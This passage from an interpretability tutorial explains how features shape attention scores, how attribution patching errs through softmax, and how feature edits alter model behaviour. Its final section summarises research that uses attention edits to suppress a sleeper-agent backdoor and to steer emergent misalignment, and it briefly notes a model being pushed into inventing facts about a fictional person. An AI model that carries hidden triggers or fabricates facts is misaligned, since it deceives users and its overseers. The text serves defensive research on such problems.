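When we delete a feature from a single key, the log-odds of that key's weight always fall by exactly the feature's contribution. If the weight is $a$ before the deletion and $a'$ after it,

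$$\ln\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - c_i$$

This holds for any number of other keys, as long as their scores stay fixed. But a fall in log-odds from 10 to 5.6 barely changes what the head copies. Anyone testing a feature should therefore compare its contributions across the competing keys and report the change in both the score and the attention weight.

Deleting a query-side feature changes the score of every key at once. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, give the condition for this to matter: an edit to the query changes the pattern only if it shifts some keys' scores by different amounts. For an edit that adds a vector $r$ to the query, the lead of key $j$ over key $m$ changes by

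$$\frac{r\cdot(k_j-k_m)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Deleting U, the stronger query-side feature in the running example, lowers the first key's score by 3.6. If it also lowers the single rival key's score by 3.6, the first key's attention weight stays at 0.88. If the rival's score falls by only 1.6, the two keys tie and the weight drops to 0.50.

### Features that suppress an effect from another position

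Deleting one of the rival's features can also change how much attention the first key receives. If the deleted feature contributed −3.0, the rival's score rises to 5.4 and the first key's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.27, although nothing about the first key has changed. A list of the first key's features would not show this. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of QK attributions. They can compute the contributions at every position but have to look for the important inhibitory ones by hand.

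Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such effects automatically in GPT-2 Small. They trained an SAE on each head's output, then tried to explain when each output feature becomes active using two kinds of score computed from the weights. The attention score for a pair of input features is their pairwise attention potential without the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. The value score for a key-side feature measures how much the output feature's activation rises when the head copies that key-side feature.

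The simplest extracted rules have the form "if feature $k$ appears earlier in the text than feature $q$, the output feature activates". In an *absence rule*, a third feature elsewhere in the text, the distractor, suppresses this effect. The distractor has a higher attention score with $q$ than $k$ does, and a negative value score.

One output feature, for example, usually activates at "com" near the end of a web address, because the head attends from "com" to "://". If "twitter" is also in the text, it draws some of the attention away and the output feature is suppressed:

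| Key-side feature | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The value score for "twitter" is almost zero, so copying it has little direct effect on the output feature. The token suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

Friedman and colleagues found a distractor for most of the output features they examined. This count is lenient because each search needed to find only one feature in a dictionary of 24,576 input features that met the definition, even if it never occurs in the same text as the other two features. In real text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a simple rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in these examples on average.

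They also tested the effect in the first layer by taking texts that matched a rule and prepending one to four copies of a word that activates the distractor. The output feature's activation fell further with each added copy. This is good evidence that distractors can suppress a feature, although the added words also make the text less natural.

Some output features depend on how often a word occurs. For example, one in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Softmax can produce this behaviour even when the individual scores don't change. If every "games" token has the same score as the beginning-of-text token, and all other scores are very low, one occurrence receives half of the attention and three together receive three quarters. Friedman and colleagues give only a few examples of such counting rules, so it isn't clear how common they are.

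They assume in their search that the key-side feature that attracts the attention also supplies the useful content, though they recognise that this often isn't so. A head might attend to a token because of its position and then copy its meaning, so deleting the feature with the highest value score wouldn't change the attention pattern.

### From the attention weight to the output

A change in the pattern matters only if the tokens that gain attention supply something different from those that lose it. Let $z$ be an output we care about, such as the model's score for the next token "urs", and let $g_m$ be the sensitivity of $z$ to the attention weight on key $m$. For small changes in what the head copies,

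$$\Delta z \approx \sum_m (a'_m-a_m)\,g_m$$

With two keys, this equals $(a'_1-a_1)(g_1-g_2)$. Deleting B in the running example moves 0.80 of the attention to the rival. But if both tokens have the same value vector, $g_1=g_2$ and the output doesn't change.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "attention self-repair" for cases where removing a score doesn't change the head's output because softmax moves the attention to another token with the same value. In the paper's example, three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, because the other token then gets all the attention. Removing both moves the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

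To see how often self-repair happens in language models, Edin and colleagues looked at the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and all such tokens had nearly the same sensitivity $g_m$. Every input contained such cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. They acknowledge that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but self-repair is evidently common.

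If a feature has a large effect on the attention pattern but none on the output, another token may be supplying the same information. Deleting the feature from all the tokens with similar values would show whether it helps the head choose those tokens over the rest of the text.

### Why gradient shortcuts fail

Testing every feature's effect on the output would take one run of the model per feature and token. Testing neurons the same way would take one run per neuron and token, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla about 2.7 billion such combinations.

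Attribution patching is a common shortcut that estimates the effect of each proposed change by multiplying it by the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change at that point. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for every component. This works well when the output responds roughly linearly, but less well through softmax, which is nonlinear.

The gradient of a key's attention weight with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.105 at a weight of 0.88. The shortcut predicts that deleting B will lower the weight by 0.46, but the actual drop is 0.80. It predicts that deleting C will raise the weight by 0.31, to about 1.2, which is impossible because a weight can't exceed 1.

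The shortcut's worst errors occur when the weight is already close to 0 or 1, a condition called softmax saturation. Suppose one key is 10 points ahead and a single feature contributes 12 of its points. Deleting that feature would lower the weight from nearly 1 to 0.12. But the gradient at the starting point is only 0.000045, so the shortcut predicts a fall of 0.0005 and would rank this decisive feature among the least important.

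Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing softmax exactly and using a gradient only for what comes after it. Their method, AtP\*, handles a changed query or key as follows:

1. Combine the changed query with the original keys, or the changed key with the original queries.
2. Recompute the attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the sensitivity $g_m$.
4. Add up the results. For a changed key, include every later query that can attend to it.

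Step 3 uses the formula for $\Delta z$ above. An efficient implementation corrects every query and key with less compute than two extra forward passes. The same correction works for SAE features, because $c_i$ gives the new score directly.

They tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt named Barcelona and asked for the country, and they replaced the values of components with those from a prompt about Beijing. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, especially where the replacement changed attention a lot. The softmax correction removed most of these errors.

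AtP\* also addresses cancellation between effects. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make an important component look negligible. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward run once for each layer, with that layer's gradient blocked, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

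They still recommend checking the highest-ranked components by actually replacing them, because the method isn't guaranteed to find everything. They tested neurons and whole query, key and value vectors, not SAE features, on a small number of prompts.

More recent work suggests that later layers cause much of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component they changed, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They add a second-order term to the estimate:

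$$\Delta z \approx \nabla z\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $z$. Computing this term takes one extra backward pass. Researchers can also divide the change into several steps and add up the estimates.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. All three rows are for sentences like the Mary-and-John ones.

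| Model | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

One step made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse because the changes there were too large for the approximation. To detect unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and treat a ratio above about 0.3 as a warning. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

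In the saturated example, this ratio is about 6, so the check would flag the feature. But a single second-order step predicts a fall of only 0.004 in the weight, while five steps predict a fall of 1.01, much closer to the true 0.88. Recomputing softmax gives the exact answer with little extra computation, so it is better for changes to a query or key. A second-order term could then improve the estimate for later layers. Zhang and Wang did not include AtP\* in their comparison, and no one seems to have tested this combination on SAE features.

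Edin and colleagues address self-repair by changing what the gradient estimates. During the backward pass only, they recompute softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the attention weights more even. The resulting gradient approximates the effect of changing several scores together. Combined with two other modifications, this method averaged 2.13 on a benchmark of how well the selected connections reproduce a model's behaviour, while the best alternative that they could compare on every task averaged 1.56. The two methods performed similarly on a second metric.

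The temperature change probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Edin and colleagues removed one modification at a time on a related task, removing this one usually did much less harm than removing either of the others. Zhang and Wang found that, on 12 of 13 tasks, the combined method was worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effect of replacing a single head. This is expected because the combined method estimates joint effects. The AtP\* correction is the appropriate method for estimating the effect of deleting a single feature.

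### When other heads compensate

Even if one head stops attending to a token, other heads may still copy information from it. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to edit fewer than half as many heads when they froze the other heads' attention patterns.

Kamath and colleagues' explanation is that a head in a later layer begins to attend to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. Freezing the attention patterns prevents this, so comparing results with and without freezing helps separate two kinds of backup. Freezing removes the help of heads that start copying the name only in response to the edit, but not the help of any that may already have been copying it. The fall in the number of heads suggests that backup triggered by the edit is substantial, but the researchers left a closer study for later.

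A small change in the output after deleting a feature at a single head doesn't show that the head is unimportant, because other heads may compensate. Running the deletion twice, first with the other heads' attention patterns free to change and then with them frozen, gives an idea of how much they do. The frozen run is better for measuring what this head contributes through its attention pattern, while the free run shows what the whole model does without the feature.

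### Deleting a feature for one head or for the whole model

Kamath and colleagues changed the features only where the chosen heads computed their scores. Many experiments instead edit the residual stream, which has much broader effects. Suppose we subtract feature $i$ from the residual stream at the first key token. Leaving aside normalisation, the head's averaged value vector changes by

$$\Delta o = \sum_m (a'_m-a_m)\,W_V x_m \;-\; a'_1 f_i\,W_V d_i$$

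The sum is the effect of moving attention between tokens, and the last term is the effect of removing the feature from what the head copies. If we delete the feature only from the head's key input, the last term disappears.

In the induction head from earlier, the feature "I follow D" drives the score, while "this token is urs" mainly affects what the head copies. Removing either feature from the residual stream could stop the model from predicting "urs", so someone who measured only the prediction might wrongly conclude that both control attention.

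Editing the residual stream also changes the token's own queries, its keys for every other head, and the input to the MLP and all later layers. Luo and colleagues contrast this with adding a vector to a head's queries, which changes only that head's scores directly. To find out how an edit to the residual stream works, we can compare four runs:

1. Edit only the head's key input.
2. Edit only its value input, with its attention pattern frozen.
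3. Edit the residual stream, with all later attention patterns frozen.
4. Edit the residual stream and let everything change.

The difference between the last two runs is the part of the effect that depends on changes in later attention patterns. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines the effect "through attention weights" this way.

They also show that the size of an effect can be misleading. They studied methods that train a direction so that copying it from one input to another changes the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on movie reviews, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input, because the rest of the vector normally counteracts this shift and was not copied. In middle layers too, copying a learned direction often had a larger effect than copying the whole vector, mostly by changing attention.

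Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to training objectives that reward a larger effect. SAE directions are trained for reconstruction instead, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But researchers could introduce a similar bias by choosing the feature or edit strength that changes the output most.

### Unknown entities and factual recall

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, connect SAE features to both attention and behaviour. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched for SAE features that were active almost exclusively on one group across all four types of entity. The features that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers, at around layer 9 in the smaller model.

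In Gemma 2 2B, some heads in later layers move facts from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream at the entity's last token, the heads attended to that token less, even if the entity was known. Adding the known-entity direction made them attend to it more. The unknown-entity features had a weaker effect in the 9B model.

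They measured refusals in the chat version of the model, using 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%. Removing that direction from everything the model can write to its residual stream made refusals much rarer. The model had declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it gave his birth date as August 1, 1994 when they added the known-entity direction.

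These results show that the features affect both attention and refusal, but not that they cause refusal by lowering attention. The edits changed the residual stream several layers before the fact-moving heads, so they could work through values, MLPs or other heads. In the refusal experiments, Ferrando and colleagues also edited the tokens after the question, so the feature could influence the answer without changing attention to the entity. Editing only the keys of the fact-moving heads would test more directly whether lower attention causes refusal.

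The edits were also very strong. In the refusal experiments, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. If the two are roughly perpendicular, their sum is about 2.2 times as long as the original, and normalisation shrinks the original vector's contribution to less than half. This could lower attention scores even if they did not depend on the added direction. But Ferrando and colleagues compared the effect on attention with that of a random vector of the same length, so normalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

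Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern therefore appears beyond the original models, but an SAE may not be necessary to find it. As the title suggests, making a model invent more answers is different from making its confidence match its knowledge.

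### Changing behaviour through queries and keys

Luo and colleagues edited only queries, so their results are clearer evidence that changes in scores can alter behaviour. They added a vector to the queries that was meant to make a model more truthful, then removed its components along the main directions in which keys differ. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the gain in truthfulness. It also restored performance on reasoning and mathematics tests, which the original edit had lowered.

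The damage seems to come from losing attention on a few important tokens. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 usually received 80% of a head's attention. When Luo and colleagues blocked only the parts of the edit that moved attention from these tokens to others, they kept over 95% of the intended effect and reduced the loss of performance by a factor of 5 to 7. This supports the link between scores and behaviour, but it doesn't identify which features matter, because their vectors are average differences between queries, not SAE features.

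Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues edit attention at the level of features in *Feature-Resolved Attention*. The listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning provides only an abstract, which describes a way to divide attention into contributions from individual features and reports tests on two kinds of deliberately misaligned model.

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. In a sleeper agent based on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, edits to attention suppressed this behaviour completely, and in 20% of cases the model produced the original text word for word. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. Edits to the query-key part of attention gave close to 40% greater control over this behaviour than conventional steering, which adds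 a vector to the model's activations.

Manning-Coe and colleagues find the second result surprising because earlier attention edits had concentrated on what heads copy, and this result suggests that changing where heads attend can be at least as useful. The abstract doesn't define control, name the models used for emergent misalignment or explain how the researchers matched the strength of the two methods. It also doesn't specify whether the sleeper-agent edits changed scores, values or both. The 40% figure is therefore promising evidence that feature-level edits to scores can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a single feature is enough.
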